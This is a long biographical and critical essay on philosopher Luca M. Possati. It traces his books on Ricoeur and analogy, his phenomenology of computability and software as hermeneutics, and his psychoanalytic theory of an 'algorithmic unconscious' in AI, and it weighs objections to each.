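# Luca M. Possati: from Ricoeur scholarship to the philosophy of artificial intelligence

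## Training in Rome, posts in Paris and the books on Paul Ricoeur, to 2015

Luca M. Possati is an Italian-trained philosopher of technology, best known for applying psychoanalysis to artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has been a tenured assistant professor at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. He came to technology fairly late. Between 2008 and 2013 he published five books or book-length studies on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, the historians who read Ricoeur, and the idea of analogy.

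### Degrees and posts

Possati earned an MA in philosophy and a PhD in the history of philosophy and the history of ideas at Sapienza University of Rome, according to his biographies at the Paris Institute and the University of Porto, where he later worked. Neither biography lists a French degree. From 2010 to 2012 he worked at the Fonds Ricoeur and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences, and from 2013 to 2015 he was a researcher and lecturer at the Institut Catholique de Paris. His exact position from 2010 to 2012 is a little unclear. The Paris Institute calls him a researcher and lecturer, while the Porto biography lists him as a "visiting scholar" at the EHESS and an "associate researcher" at the Fonds. The Porto biography also mentions an undated stay as a visiting scholar at Louvain-la-Neuve in Belgium and an undated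 associate post at the Catholic University of Toulouse.

Possati's books use unpublished material from the Fonds Ricoeur, a library and research centre that keeps Ricoeur's working papers, including lectures, reading notes and drafts. Possati has also translated various works by Ricoeur into Italian.

### Ricoeur, in brief

Ricoeur, who died in 2005, joined phenomenology and hermeneutics, and Possati went on using both. Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded around 1900, is the philosophical description of lived experience from the first-person point of view. Hermeneutics is the philosophical study of interpretation, first of texts and then of actions, history and artefacts. Ricoeur spoke of a "graft" of hermeneutics onto phenomenology, and Lelièvre (2023) notes in *Herméneutique et horizon anthropologique de la phénoménologie dans la philosophie ricœurienne* that commentators have often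 repeated the phrase.

The graft responds to a doubt about self-knowledge. Descartes had doubted everything except his own thinking, the Cogito. Ricoeur learned from Marx, Nietzsche and Freud that consciousness can be wrong about itself too. If that is right, people cannot find out who they are just by looking inward. They have to do it indirectly, by interpreting signs, symbols and texts. Possati (2013) quotes Ricoeur's formula for this in *Ricœur et Deleuze, lecteurs de Spinoza*, an article on Ricoeur's debt to Spinoza. According to this formula, the self is a task and is never simply given, and reflection is the effort to recover the "I" of "I think" in the mirror of its objects, its works and its acts.

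Descartes appears in Possati's published work mainly as the author of a position that Ricoeur moved away from. Neither the University of Twente's list of Possati's books nor the list of his papers on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes a title on Descartes.

### The historians and the young Ricoeur

*Ricoeur e l'esperienza storica* ("Ricoeur and historical experience", 2008) grew out of Possati's doctoral thesis. It concerns the Annales school, the French historians around the journal of that name, who had turned from kings and battles to economies, societies and slow change. Ricoeur disagreed with them in *Temps et récit* ("Time and Narrative", three volumes, 1983–1985), where he argued that even the most quantitative history always keeps some connection to storytelling.

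Possati's book traced how the Annales absorbed the theses of *Temps et récit* and how this affected the journal's method, down to the "critical turn" that the historian Bernard Lepetit promoted there at the end of the 1980s. A short notice by Bobbi (2009), in *Libri ricevuti*, describes the book as an "annalist" reading of Ricoeur, and expressly not the reverse. Dosse (1996), in *Paul Ricoeur et l'écriture de l'histoire ou comment Paul Ricoeur révolutionne l'histoire*, instead presents a quarrel, setting Ricoeur's offer of dialogue against the school's "self-satisfied triumphalism". Possati's claim about influence is easier to check than most claims in the Ricoeur literature, because readers can examine whether the journal's methodological articles changed in the direction of Ricoeur's book.

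Possati then devoted a study to Lepetit alone. *Bernard Lepetit e i percorsi della storia sperimentale* ("Bernard Lepetit and the paths of experimental history", 2009) takes up the first 101 pages of an issue of the journal *Storiografia*. Lepetit had died in March 1996, a year after the publication of *Les formes de l'expérience*, a volume of twelve essays that he edited. Siari Tengour (1997), in *Histoire LEPETIT, Bernard.- Les formes de l'expérience*, welcomed the volume for its new approaches to social history. The study's subject follows from the thesis, since the 2008 book stops at Lepetit's critical turn.

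In *L'affermazione originaria* ("Original affirmation", 2012), Possati turned from the historians to Ricoeur's early work. According to its subtitle, the book studies thought and action in Ricoeur from 1930 to 1950. Ricoeur took the term "original affirmation" from the French philosopher Jean Nabert, and Possati explains Ricoeur's use of it in an article on Spinoza. For Ricoeur, human beings never coincide with themselves, because they are always mediating between something finite in them and something infinite. Yet beneath this gap is an effort to exist. Ricoeur calls the effort a desire because nothing ever satisfies it, but he insists that it affirms a particular being and is more than a lack. Amalric, in *Affermazione originaria, attestazione, riconoscimento*, traces the concept from *Fallible Man* (1960) to Ricoeur's last works and finds a deep continuity. Possati places the concept's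 root at least a decade before *Fallible Man*, since the period he studies ends in 1950.

### *Ricœur face à l'analogie*

The most ambitious of the early books appeared in French in the same year, with the subtitle "between theology and deconstruction". According to the publisher's summary on PhilPeople, it hypothesizes that an unfinished philosophy of analogy runs through everything Ricoeur wrote, and that analogy is decisive at several levels of his thought without ever becoming an explicit topic. The hypothesis is bold, since Ricoeur seldom made analogy a theme. The following account draws on Romele's long review, *Luca M. Possati, Ricœur face à l'analogie* (2012). Romele grants at the outset that the notion is not dominant in Ricoeur, but considers this new way of reading him the book's main merit.

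Possati found the key in the work of Enzo Melandri (1926–1993), an Italian philosopher whose study of analogy, *La linea e il circolo* ("The line and the circle"), had few readers, although Giorgio Agamben called it a masterpiece of twentieth-century European philosophy. In the strict sense, an analogy is a proportion, which compares relations: A is to B as C is to D. According to an essay in Doppiozero, Melandri held that analogy becomes necessary where logic falls short, and that it fills this space without becoming irrational. Possati says in a footnote that Melandri's work is present in all his research. He mainly borrowed a method, which Melandri called archaeological and had adapted from Michel Foucault and from Ricoeur's book on Freud. The archaeologist takes a pair of opposites that thought seems unable to do without and looks for an older, living analogy beneath them. The opposition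 then turns out to be a movement between two poles.

Possati applied this to the pair of God and the human body, mostly through a close reading of *Le volontaire et l'involontaire* ("Freedom and Nature", 1950), Ricoeur's first major work on the will. For God, he also used an archival find, Ricoeur's unpublished 1942 plan for his thesis on the will. In its second part, Ricoeur asks how human freedom can exist alongside grace if God determines everything. He answers that a person is free "in God" and not "in the face of God". Possati reads this as an analogy between the human act of deciding and the power that completely determines it, and calls it the analogy of Transcendence.

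The analogies of the body are horizontal and do not depend on God. A person's body is partly foreign to them because it gets hungry whether or not they want it to. Imagination reduces this foreignness by extending the need with an image of the thing needed. For Possati, desire is this extension. A bare need happens to a person, but the will can take up a desire and make it part of a project.

The book's thesis is that these two kinds of analogy are themselves analogous. Possati takes a position between T. Nkeramihigo, who reads *Le volontaire et l'involontaire* as a defence of faith, and R. Jacques, who finds nothing in it beyond the human world. Ricoeur uses the term "absolute involuntary" for what is foreign in us and will never yield to the will, namely character, the unconscious and life. Possati argues that it points by analogy to Transcendence. He was therefore already writing about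 the unconscious in 2012, as one of the things in a person that the person did not choose.

Possati turns to Karl Barth, the Swiss Protestant theologian, because Barth had worked on the relation between two analogies. The *analogia entis*, or analogy of being, says that creatures resemble God simply by existing. The *analogia fidei*, or analogy of faith, allows a likeness only where God reveals himself and someone believes. Hans Urs von Balthasar thought that the later Barth let the analogy of faith rest on the analogy of being. Bruce McCormack, and K. L. Johnson more radically, hold that Barth never gave up the priority of grace. Possati leans towards McCormack and Johnson, writing that in Barth's *Dogmatics* being presupposes faith. He also suggests that the two analogies are linked because Barth treats being as an event or act, so humans resemble God in what they do. On this reading, the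 human decision to believe is like God's decision to be gracious, though the two differ in every other respect. Human action receives its truth from God's action, and not the reverse.

Possati uses Ricoeur's idea of joy to correct this. He wants to keep the link while giving human beings back a capacity to decide and act that is really theirs. In *Finitude et culpabilité* (1960), Ricoeur says that anguish is the feeling of our distance from being, while joy attests that we have a share in it. Joy therefore gives a kind of knowledge by analogy, in Kant's sense: it tells us only how what lies beyond experience relates to the world, not what it is. Barth treats interpretation as a language that faith has won, whereas in Possati's reading of Ricoeur, people learn to act in the world by interpreting, and this makes them happy. "I read, I become the text," he writes. This is a free reading of Ricoeur,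 and Romele speaks of a Ricoeurism that goes beyond Ricoeur.

In the last chapter Possati moves faster and proposes a concept of his own, the "grammata-analogy". The name alludes to Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction, who used the term *différance* for his view that meaning in a text never settles, because every sign depends on its differences from others and defers to them. Possati takes Ricoeur's main concepts and notes that each contains the source of its own failure. Symbols turn into idols, living metaphors die, narrative patterns wear out, and the other person remains other even when imagined as another self. Because each figure fails, it refers on to the next. Possati's answer to *différance* is that, through analogy, the failure of meaning keeps meaning going. Romele found the idea attractive as a reply to critics who think Ricoeur never took deconstruction seriously enough.

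### Romele's objections

Romele, who later wrote the book *Digital Hermeneutics*, was less happy with the account of how the grammata-analogy works. He wanted to know how a human capacity and a divine act can be connected, and he thought that answering "by analogy" only restated the question. He complained that the grammata-analogy designates a movement or principle whose functioning is totally obscure. In his view, Derrida had been wiser, because he preferred to show *différance* at work in particular texts and distrusted any theory of it.

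Possati's own examples make this objection hard to answer. When a symbol has hardened into an idol, people might simply be left with the idol, with no reason to move on to metaphor or narrative. The book needs to explain what drives the passage from one figure to the next, and a list of things that decay does not explain it. In the book's defense, the project is only a sketch in the final chapter, and Romele did call the concept potentially fruitful.

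Romele makes a related complaint about Possati's reading of Ricoeur, which treats symbol, metaphor, narrative and the other self as manifestations of a single process. Romele thinks that they are rival answers to the question of how that process happens, each more complex than the one before, and that each seems to end in failure. If he is right, Possati has mistaken successive attempts at an answer for examples of the same thing, and the history of Ricoeur's thought loses most of its point.

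Romele also thought that Possati did not challenge Ricoeur enough, since he uses Ricoeur to correct Barth but never uses Barth to test Ricoeur. Yet for Barth, the analogy of faith determines a person completely, including the ability to believe. Perhaps a notion that strong cannot have any relation to human capacities, even an analogical one, and this may be exactly what Barth had to teach.

The last and most serious doubt is whether there must be an analogy between human analogies and Transcendence. Possati, like Barth and Ricoeur, believes there must be. He does not argue for this, although he discusses the French philosopher Jocelyn Benoist, whose work might have led him to question it. Romele suggests that perhaps all analogies stay within the human world, or at least that the ones that do are enough for a rich theory of interpretation. Readers without religious commitments will probably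 see the strength of this objection immediately. Accepting it would still leave much of the book intact, including the account of need, imagination and desire.

### After the analogy book

Possati's Spinoza article came out a year later in the journal that had carried the review. He framed it as a conversation between Ricoeur, Gilles Deleuze and Spinoza, not as a reply to Romele, but it bears on two of the objections. Spinoza's *conatus* is the effort by which each thing strives to persevere in its being. Ricoeur draws on it in his book on Freud, which Possati would use again when he turned to AI. In that book, Ricoeur says that an idea in someone's mind obeys two laws. It is about something, and it also expresses a life, an effort or a desire. The second function interferes with the first and can distort it, so ideas need interpreting as well as checking. This is a mechanism of sorts, which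 is more than the grammata-analogy had offered, and it explains why meaning goes wrong, though not why one failed figure should lead to another.

The article's position on Transcendence is harder to classify. Possati finds in Spinoza a reality that generates itself and has no underlying metaphysical substance, which sounds like the purely immanent theory Romele had asked for. But he also keeps Spinoza's intellectual love of God as the final goal of interpretation. The analogy book had ended in much the same way, with a passage where Ricoeur speaks of our dependence on a primordial power that Spinoza "still" calls God.

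*La ripetizione creatrice* ("Creative repetition", 2013) was the last of the early books. Its title no longer names Ricoeur. The subtitle names "the space of analogy" along with Melandri and Derrida, who had respectively supplied the previous book's method and its challenge. In the Spinoza article, Possati also uses "creative repetition" to describe what Ricoeur wanted to do with Heidegger's *Being and Time*, which was to go through it again to get something new out of it.

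Possati's papers on Ricoeur and Husserl addressed narrower questions. In one listed on PhilPeople, he argues that politics both does and does not complete ethics in Ricoeur, because political life realises the aim of living well but power brings a violence that morality cannot regulate. In another, he argues that Husserl's *noema*, roughly the object just as someone experiences it, is ambiguous because the method that produces it has a contradictory aim. A third paper returns to analogy in a more modest form, which readers can test because it compares two definite things, text and action. Ricoeur had proposed that we can understand an action much as we understand a text, and Possati argues that this comparison explains the tensions in Ricoeur's practical philosophy, especially the one between social life and institutions.

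## Computability and software as interpretation, 2017–2022

Four years after *La ripetizione creatrice*, Possati published the book *L'inconsistenza del numero* ("The inconsistency of number", 2017), which offers a hypothesis about the nature of computability. *Games, Iteration, Numbers* (2019) is a philosophical introduction to computability theory. The subject was new, but Possati kept much of his earlier method. In the essay *Osservazioni sul numero e sulla computabilità*, Possati (2017) proposes a "phenomenology of computability" that will proceed archaeologically. Melandri had used the term "archaeology" for digging beneath an accepted opposition. Possati wanted to dig beneath the rules of logic, to something that comes before theory and language.

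### What computation is

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps for reaching a result. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following an algorithm.

Possati wants to start earlier, with what people have to assume before they can count anything. His answer is that computing always presupposes an interpretation of identity. Leibniz held that if two things have all their properties in common, they are really one thing:

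∀x∀y[∀F(Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y]

Max Black replied in 1952 by imagining a universe that contains only two iron spheres, exactly alike. Michael Della Rocca asked how Black could know that there were two spheres and not a hundred. Ian Hacking pointed out that in a curved space, a single sphere could be at a distance from itself. A similar puzzle arises in mathematics with *i* and −*i*, the two square roots of −1. They have the same relational properties, so philosophers who define numbers by their place in a structure have trouble explaining why these are two numbers.

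Possati thinks that Black left his argument open to objection by choosing physical objects, because one sphere might always have a hidden property that distinguishes it from the other. He therefore borrows the idea of non-existent objects from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong and invents two that have only the properties he gives them. These objects, *x* and *y*, both have the properties *b* and *e*, and they sit in a frame with two positions and a distance between them. Their qualities are the same, yet there are two of them. Possati calls this violation of Leibniz's principle "iteration" and takes it to be the logical root of number. Tally marks are a rough analogy, since each mark repeats the one before it but adds one to the count.

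Possati wants to keep Leibniz's principle but allow violations of it in certain cases. This leaves *x* and *y* both identical and not identical. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2. Possati therefore turns to paraconsistent logic, which blocks that inference, and accepts that some contradictions are true.

The construction is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the frame. If position counts as a property, then *x* and *y* have different properties and the contradiction disappears. If it does not, Possati needs another reason for saying that there are two objects, and the reason he gives is that he has named two and counts two. Della Rocca could ask Possati the same question he asked Black.

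Possati also claims that all numbers are in principle computable, although nobody can show this for every number. This is false in Turing's sense, because there are countably many programs but uncountably many real numbers. Possati sets out to distinguish two senses of computability, so the claim would have to rest on a sense other than Turing's. The University of Twente page lists two reviews of the 2017 book, in *Dialegesthai* and *Phenomenological Reviews*, and none of the 2019 book.

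### Porto and the definition of software

Possati developed his philosophy of software as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Porto, where he also worked on artificial intelligence and data visualization. The University of Twente page lists this post as 2019–2023, while the older Paris Institute biography lists it as 2018–2022. Either way, it overlaps with his post at Delft, which began in 2021.

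Among media theorists, Friedrich Kittler wrote that there is no software, only voltages in hardware, while Lev Manovich wrote that there is only software. In *Software as Hermeneutics*, Possati (2022) tries to settle the dispute by defining software as a combination of a problem, an algorithm that solves it, and code that expresses the algorithm in a formal language. None of these is software by itself. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages, and a string of ones and zeros means nothing on its own.

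In a 2020 article, Possati had given a longer list of conditions: software is a form of engineering, engineers do it in a kind of writing not made for reading, they produce written instructions of various types, and a physical machine executes them. The condition about writing is the unusual one. People write recipes for others to read, but a computer "reads" a program by writing it again somewhere else, in another language or another part of its memory. Possati takes this idea from the media theorist Wendy Chun. Programmers do read each other's code, and Possati explains in the book that he only means that reading is not its main purpose.

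### What software shares with a text

Ricoeur wrote little about technology, but Possati thinks Ricoeur's account of texts fits software well. According to Ricoeur, writing frees a text from its author's intention, the author's situation, and its first readers. He called this distanciation. Distanciation makes appropriation possible, in which later readers make the text their own and come to understand their lives differently. For Possati, software takes distanciation further than any book, because a program can act in the world without anyone reading it. Users appropriate the program by interacting with it.

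Possati also borrows the three stages that Ricoeur distinguished in *Temps et récit*. People must know what an action is before they can follow a story, and Ricoeur called this knowledge prefiguration. In configuration, the story arranges separate events into a plot. In refiguration, reading changes how people see the world and act in it.

Software goes through the same stages in Possati's account. It starts from a practical problem that people already understand. Programmers turn the problem into instructions, and a compiler translates them into machine code. The machine then acts, which changes what its users can do. An operating system, for example, has to fit thousands of tiny processes into human time, and this changes the pace at which people work and communicate.

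Ricoeur compared making a plot to what Kant called reflective judgement, in which the mind has particulars and must find what unifies them. In *Digital Reflective Judgement*, Possati (2020) goes further and calls software itself a form of reflective judgement. This description applies more clearly to the people who write software than to the software itself.

### The example of a video game

Possati works through the example of *Assassin's Creed Odyssey*, a 2018 Ubisoft game set in Greece during the Peloponnesian War. The player follows one of two siblings, Alexios or Kassandra, and can fight, fall in love, or talk to philosophers. The player can also ignore the main plot and go for a walk in an unknown forest.

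All of this depends on code the player never sees, and Possati thinks the code has to stay hidden for the experience to work. Showing it on a second screen would not help much. Most players could not read it, and even a programmer could not be sure that those lines were producing the scene, because different algorithms can produce the same scene. Possati calls this a break between code and lived experience. He then asks what makes the player's experience a coherent whole, given that the code contains nothing like it.

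Possati's answer is design. Designers imagine what players will see and do, and shape the code, screen and controller accordingly, so that players feel no need to look for the code. He considers design a hermeneutic act because it both interprets and changes people's experience.

One objection is that most technology hides how it works, since people drive cars without thinking about the engine. Possati replies that a driver can open the hood and watch the engine run, whereas someone who opens a laptop sees only circuits and cannot perceive the connection between the code and the electrical impulses. This seems overstated, because a programmer can use a debugger to run a program one instruction at a time and watch the contents of memory change. The driver also cannot see why burning petrol moves a piston without knowing some physics. A laptop may differ from a car only in degree, although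 the difference is large.

The argument about design still holds despite this objection, because it depends only on the code being hidden in practice. Possati returned to video games in a 2021 paper, *Is There a Digital World?* In another paper from that year, he used data visualization to study how software shapes images and the imagination.

### How software interprets its users

Possati also claims that "software interprets us before we interpret it". He means that software contains norms that settle in advance how a system will treat people and what they can do with it. He draws on Benjamin Bratton, who describes the world's computing systems as a single structure of platforms. A platform represents a user first of all as a profile built from data about what that person does. People then adapt to the system's outputs, including its standards for what is normal. Anyone who wants to criticize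 the software will probably have to use software to do it, and so will work under some of the same norms.

Software can also change what counts as knowledge. Possati takes an example from the architectural historian Mario Carpo. Scientists traditionally study cyclones by collecting a limited number of observations, looking for a law, and applying it to the next cyclone. With enough data and computing power, they could skip the law, gather everything known about one cyclone, and run simulations until they had an answer. Carpo calls the old approach sorting and the new one searching. Possati treats the change as a case of refiguration. He also cites Judea Pearl's warning that data alone cannot show what causes what, and suggests that narrative could help because a plot connects causes with effects.

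The claim about norms is plausible even if software understands nothing, because someone decided what the profile would record. Possati ends the book with a plan for what he calls "critical code thinking", which would look for the social prejudices that such decisions build into software.

### Romele's *Digital Hermeneutics*

Romele, who had reviewed the analogy book critically, had meanwhile published *Digital Hermeneutics* (2019). Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as the first monograph to develop a hermeneutic approach to the digital. Romele argues that the "virtual never ended" and that the border between the real and the virtual has become more porous but still exists. He covers digital technology and culture broadly, whereas Possati concentrates on code.

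By this time Possati and Romele, previously author and critic, had also written together on digital hermeneutics. Possati quotes their joint text in his book and places himself halfway between Romele's work and critical code studies, in which scholars such as Mark Marino read source code for its cultural meaning. He presents the book as part of the research programme of digital hermeneutics, but the *Editors' Introduction* to an issue of the journal *Critical Hermeneutics* describes the field as still marginal and not yet a proper research programme.

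Romele and Possati also differ in ambition. In *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, Romele (2024) rejects the ontological hermeneutics of Heidegger and Gadamer, who treated interpretation as part of what it is to exist. He prefers an "ontic and pragmatic" approach, which deals with particular things and practices. Possati wanted hermeneutics to build a new ontology of the digital world.

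### Whether a program interprets anything

The main difficulty is whether "interpretation" means the same thing for a program as for a reader. Someone who reads a novel can misunderstand it, change their mind about it, or come to see their own life differently, while a compiler does none of these things. Possati nevertheless calls each step from algorithm to machine code an interpretation. He also says that code has meaning only for human beings, and that the machine has only traces, with code working there purely as a physical cause. It is hard to see how a process that strips out meaning could be interpretation in Ricoeur's sense.

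Possati replies that writing is already a form of interpretation, which he calls "material hermeneutics". He defends this with a history of mathematical notation. Descartes, whose Cogito Ricoeur had moved away from, is the "hero" of the chapter because he invented modern mathematical writing. The new notation let mathematicians discover things they could hardly have thought of without it. This is a good point about notation, but the mathematicians made the discoveries, so it does not show that signs interpret anything when nobody is using them to think.

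Possati doesn't explain what he means by interpretation until the conclusion, where he suggests that meaning is an emergent property of certain physical states of the human brain and that interpretation is the creation of meaning where it is missing. If this is right, people interpret but compilers do not. He also writes there that software is obviously not text but something more complex, although he earlier called it text par excellence. In the publisher's summary of *Software as Hermeneutics*, software is "like a text".

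The definition leaves him with a more modest position that is easier to defend. Possati says that an algorithm requires an interpretation, in the sense of a basic choice about how to build meaning, and people make that choice. The designers of *Odyssey* chose to present a mythical Greece in which the player mostly kills people, and the code imposes their choice on everyone who plays. Software can therefore carry an interpretation of the world, and change how users see it, without interpreting anything itself.

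This still leaves the question of how symbols can make a machine do something. The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner gives the line of code A := 13 + 74 a "physical interpretation", on which memory location A receives the result of physically computing 13 plus 74. Possati objects that this only restates the code in another language. He is equally dissatisfied with Timothy Colburn's talk of a "pre-established harmony" between code and machine.

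His own answer, in the 2020 article, is an analogy. People treat electrical circuits as if they were Boolean logic, the logic of true and false, and this turns a collection of silicon and voltages into a computer. Possati credits the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with seeing the analogy first, and later wrote a paper, *From Turing to Peirce*, on computation as a matter of signs. He says the analogy works but nobody can explain it. Romele had complained in 2012 that answering "by analogy" only restated the question, and the same objection could be made to Possati's answer.

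Here, though, the analogy between circuits and logic has an explanation. Two switches in series let a current through only if both are closed, which is how "and" works. Two switches in parallel need only one to be closed, like "or". Engineers build circuits so that the analogy holds, and it stops holding when a part fails. Possati notes that an analogy always leaves room for errors, and he was already beginning to read computer errors as something like Freudian slips.

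## Psychoanalysis applied to artificial intelligence, 2020–2023

Possati set out his comparison between computer errors and Freudian slips in *Algorithmic unconscious* (2020), an open-access paper that he expanded into a book the following year. He explains early on that the term "algorithmic unconscious" does not attribute consciousness, feelings or moods to machines, and he doesn't ask whether they could become conscious. He considers humans and machines "completely different beings" and uses "artificial intelligence" to name the field between them. In his view, a machine counts as intelligent only because it can work with people in a way they find useful.

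Possati takes his concept of the unconscious from Freud. It covers only what a person has repressed, rather than everything they happen not to notice. These repressed wishes and memories must stay out of consciousness but keep affecting it, and they show up in disguise in dreams and slips of the tongue. Possati asks how technology helps form this human unconscious, how people project it onto machines, and how machines change it in return.

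Possati starts from a 2019 proposal by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues to study "machine behaviour" much as biologists study animals, by watching what systems do in their surroundings. One of his examples is a robot that learns to compensate for damage in less than two minutes, without diagnosing what has broken. Another, from Cathy O'Neil, is of systems that find the poorest people and bombard them with advertisements for student loans. When a recession comes, the borrowers can't find work or repay the loans, and end up poorer than before. Possati thinks nobody can understand such behaviour from the mathematics alone, and he adds psychoanalysis to the human sciences that Rahwan's group wanted to use.

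### The child, the mirror and the room

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan described how a child of six to eighteen months comes to recognize itself in a mirror. The child cannot walk yet, and an adult has to hold it up. It sees another child copying its movements, reaches out and touches glass. Then it notices that the adult and the things in the room also appear in the mirror, and that only one face there has no double in the room. The child works out that this face is its own, and it enjoys seeing as a whole a body that it can't yet control. But the image is outside the child, and reversed. Lacan concluded that people get their first identity from something foreign and never fully coincide with it. Ricoeur had also denied that people coincide with themselves, though for other reasons.

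Possati rereads the scene through the actor-network theory of Bruno Latour, a French anthropologist of science. The theory treats humans and things alike as actors that change one another within a network. The scene then has three actors: the child, the mirror, and everything else the mirror reflects, including the adult. The child becomes able to recognise duplicates, and the mirror, which had been an object resting on a table, becomes the place where the child looks for itself. The mirror's reflections lead the child to recognise itself, and the child only then separates itself from the rest of the world.

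The child then takes the image for itself and stops noticing the mirror, the adult and the room that helped produce it. Latour called a fact or device a black box when it works so reliably that people no longer see the process that produced it, and Possati says the self-image is a black box in this sense. He argues more broadly that the unconscious itself is "the effect of technical and material mediations".

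He treats the Oedipus complex similarly. For Lacan, the father represents the social law that separates child and mother, and language grows out of the desire that this law blocks. Possati counts language as a technology, so he concludes that the unconscious also produces technologies.

A mirror is a narrow basis for such a general claim, since blind children also develop a sense of self. In a footnote, Possati considers the objection that the child identifies with its mother and that the mirror is incidental. He answers that a child without language can only encounter the mother as one material object among others. Even if this is true, a mother is not a technology, so his reply concedes that identification does not require one.

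Repressing something is also different from losing sight of it. Most people who don't know how their phone works have no motive for not knowing. Possati's answer draws on *Laboratory Life*, in which Latour and Steve Woolgar studied the work behind scientific facts. Nobody who mentions the hormone somatostatin today thinks of the money, the laboratory or the arguments behind it. Possati says that researchers close such arguments because they fear disorder, and that a black box is therefore a denial of disorder. This may be true of some researchers, but he also reports Latour and Woolgar's more practical explanation, that reopening a settled fact takes too many resources.

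### How people find a mind in a speech recogniser

Possati's main example is a neural network that recognises speech. He divides what happens into four phases. In the first, the project, people set out to build a machine as intelligent as they are. In the second, interpretation, designers, engineers or users watch the machine and judge whether its behaviour resembles their own and how well it works with them, which here means whether it recognises a voice and can join a conversation. If it fails, they go back to the project. If it passes, they move to the third phase, identification, in which they attribute one of their own qualities to it, here the ability to speak, and with it a mind. Possati adds that the machine is not looking for an identity of its own, and that people just interpret its behaviour this way.

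The fourth phase is the mirror effect. The network has learned from human speech and now handles new speech by itself, so Possati says it "interprets" the people who interpreted it. People may then start to describe themselves in the machine's terms, as cognitive scientists do when they treat the mind as a computer, and a new cycle begins.

Possati sees projective identification at the root of all this. Psychoanalysts use the term for placing part of oneself in another and then relating to the other as if it had that part. The engineers put their own capacity for speech into a network and then treat it as the network's own.

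The third phase doesn't fit this example very well. Someone who dictates a letter can be happy with the software without thinking it has a mind, and engineers usually evaluate a speech recogniser by counting the words it gets wrong. Chatbots fit much better, because they answer and many users treat them as people. Possati wrote the paper more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Desire, logic, machinery and slips

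Possati describes an AI system as three competing forces: logic, the machinery that physically embodies it, and the human desire for identification. Logic and machinery limit what the system can compute, so people cannot build just anything they would like to identify with. Logic and machinery are also hard to reconcile with each other. Possati cites the historian Mark Priestley, who found that engineers developed the early computers largely independently of the logicians who studied computability. Logic began to influence computing machinery only with the programming language ALGOL, from 1958.

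Strictly speaking, the algorithmic unconscious is the set of negotiations between these three forces. Possati says that programmers and users repress these negotiations. A programmer who writes in a high-level language doesn't have to know how the compiler or the chip works, and a user doesn't have to know the language either.

The negotiations become visible again when a computing system fails. Miscomputation is any failure of such a system to do what its makers meant it to do, from hardware faults to design errors. Philosophers had already classified these failures. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, for instance, separate artefacts that don't do their job from those that do it with unwanted side effects. Possati complains that such classifications are merely technical and don't explain what a miscomputation really is.

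Possati compares miscomputations to Freudian slips. One of Freud's examples was a president of the Austrian parliament's lower house who revealed a wish by declaring a sitting closed when he meant to open it. In Possati's view, a miscomputation reveals a tension between desire, logic and machinery that people have failed to control. He therefore expects every system to keep some tendency to go wrong, and quotes the philosopher Stéphane Vial: "A computer cannot live without bugs."

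This leaves out what made Freud's example interesting. The president's mistake was informative because the word he said, "closed", matched his wish to go home. A memory chip's failure in the heat isn't evidence of what its designers wanted. The idea is more plausible for biased systems, where an error may well have something to do with the people responsible. Govrin (2025), in *Beyond the black box*, illustrates Possati's view with a hypothetical developer whose unresolved anxiety about control leads to an overzealous security algorithm, and with facial recognition that works badly for some groups. A simpler possible explanation for the facial recognition case is that the training photographs included too few people from those groups, which engineers can test by adding more. Psychoanalysis might still help explain why nobody checked the photographs.

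### Whether this is only a metaphor

Possati expects the objection that all this is just a metaphor. His imagined critic says that an analogy needs a real mechanism behind it, and that if people identify with machines, machines ought to identify with people too. The critic then asks what machine identification would produce, since human identification produced language and AI. Possati agrees that the idea of machines identifying with people is absurd, but replies that there is only one process of identification, which goes from humans to machines. Following the linguist Prakash Mondal, he says that human interpretation turns circuits and logic into an AI system. The interpretation isn't arbitrary, because logic and machinery constrain it.

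The reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but it undercuts Possati's reason for choosing Latour. Latour puts humans and things on the same footing, and Possati now says that the human being is "the main actor". He also still hasn't given his critic a mechanism on the machine's side, since projection happens in people. The term "algorithmic unconscious" covers both what people project onto machines and the engineering they don't see, and only the first of these is unconscious in Freud's sense. Possati also departs from his own disclaimer at the end of the paper, where he asks whether AI systems can get sick and whether "neurosis" and "psychosis" might apply to them.

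In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) make a similar complaint about work close to Possati's. They criticise two sets of authors who see something like repression in the way chatbots leave out less probable answers. One set, Heimann and Hübener, draws on Possati. Black and Johanssen object that human subjects are born into language, are shaped by early relationships, and repress things because of conflict and trauma, and that none of this applies to AI. Possati's disclaimer answers most of this objection, but the objection still applies to his claim that the negotiations inside an AI system are "repressed". Black and Johanssen propose studying ChatGPT through its relations with developers and users, which is close to what Possati had suggested in 2020.

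Govrin holds that algorithms cannot replicate the unconscious, although the unconscious shapes them. Govrin bases the first claim on the psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte-Blanco's view that the unconscious treats every relation as reversible, so that if John is Peter's father, Peter is also John's. Govrin argues that algorithms can't do this because they run on classical logic. But a programmer can easily write code that treats "father of" as reversible, and Possati had worked with a logic that tolerates contradictions. Govrin largely adopts the second claim from Possati.

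### What the 2021 book adds

*The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021) keeps the reading of Lacan and Latour but gives more weight to projective identification, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as "an emotional and imaginative exchange between humans and machines". Possati also presents his approach as a form of "therapy" that would examine projective identification in groups of professional programmers and designers, along with the errors, noise and biases of AI systems. This could produce the evidence that the theory lacks, because if a team's anxieties shape its code, an analyst who knows the team should be able to predict some of its bugs.

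Possati also discusses sleep. Some spiking neural networks, which imitate how nerve cells fire, need periods of rest to integrate new information and recover their balance. *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, a 2025 paper, draws on his discussion to ask whether an AI could dream. Freud, though, held that a dream disguises a wish, and a network that needs rest to stay stable has no wish for a dream to disguise.

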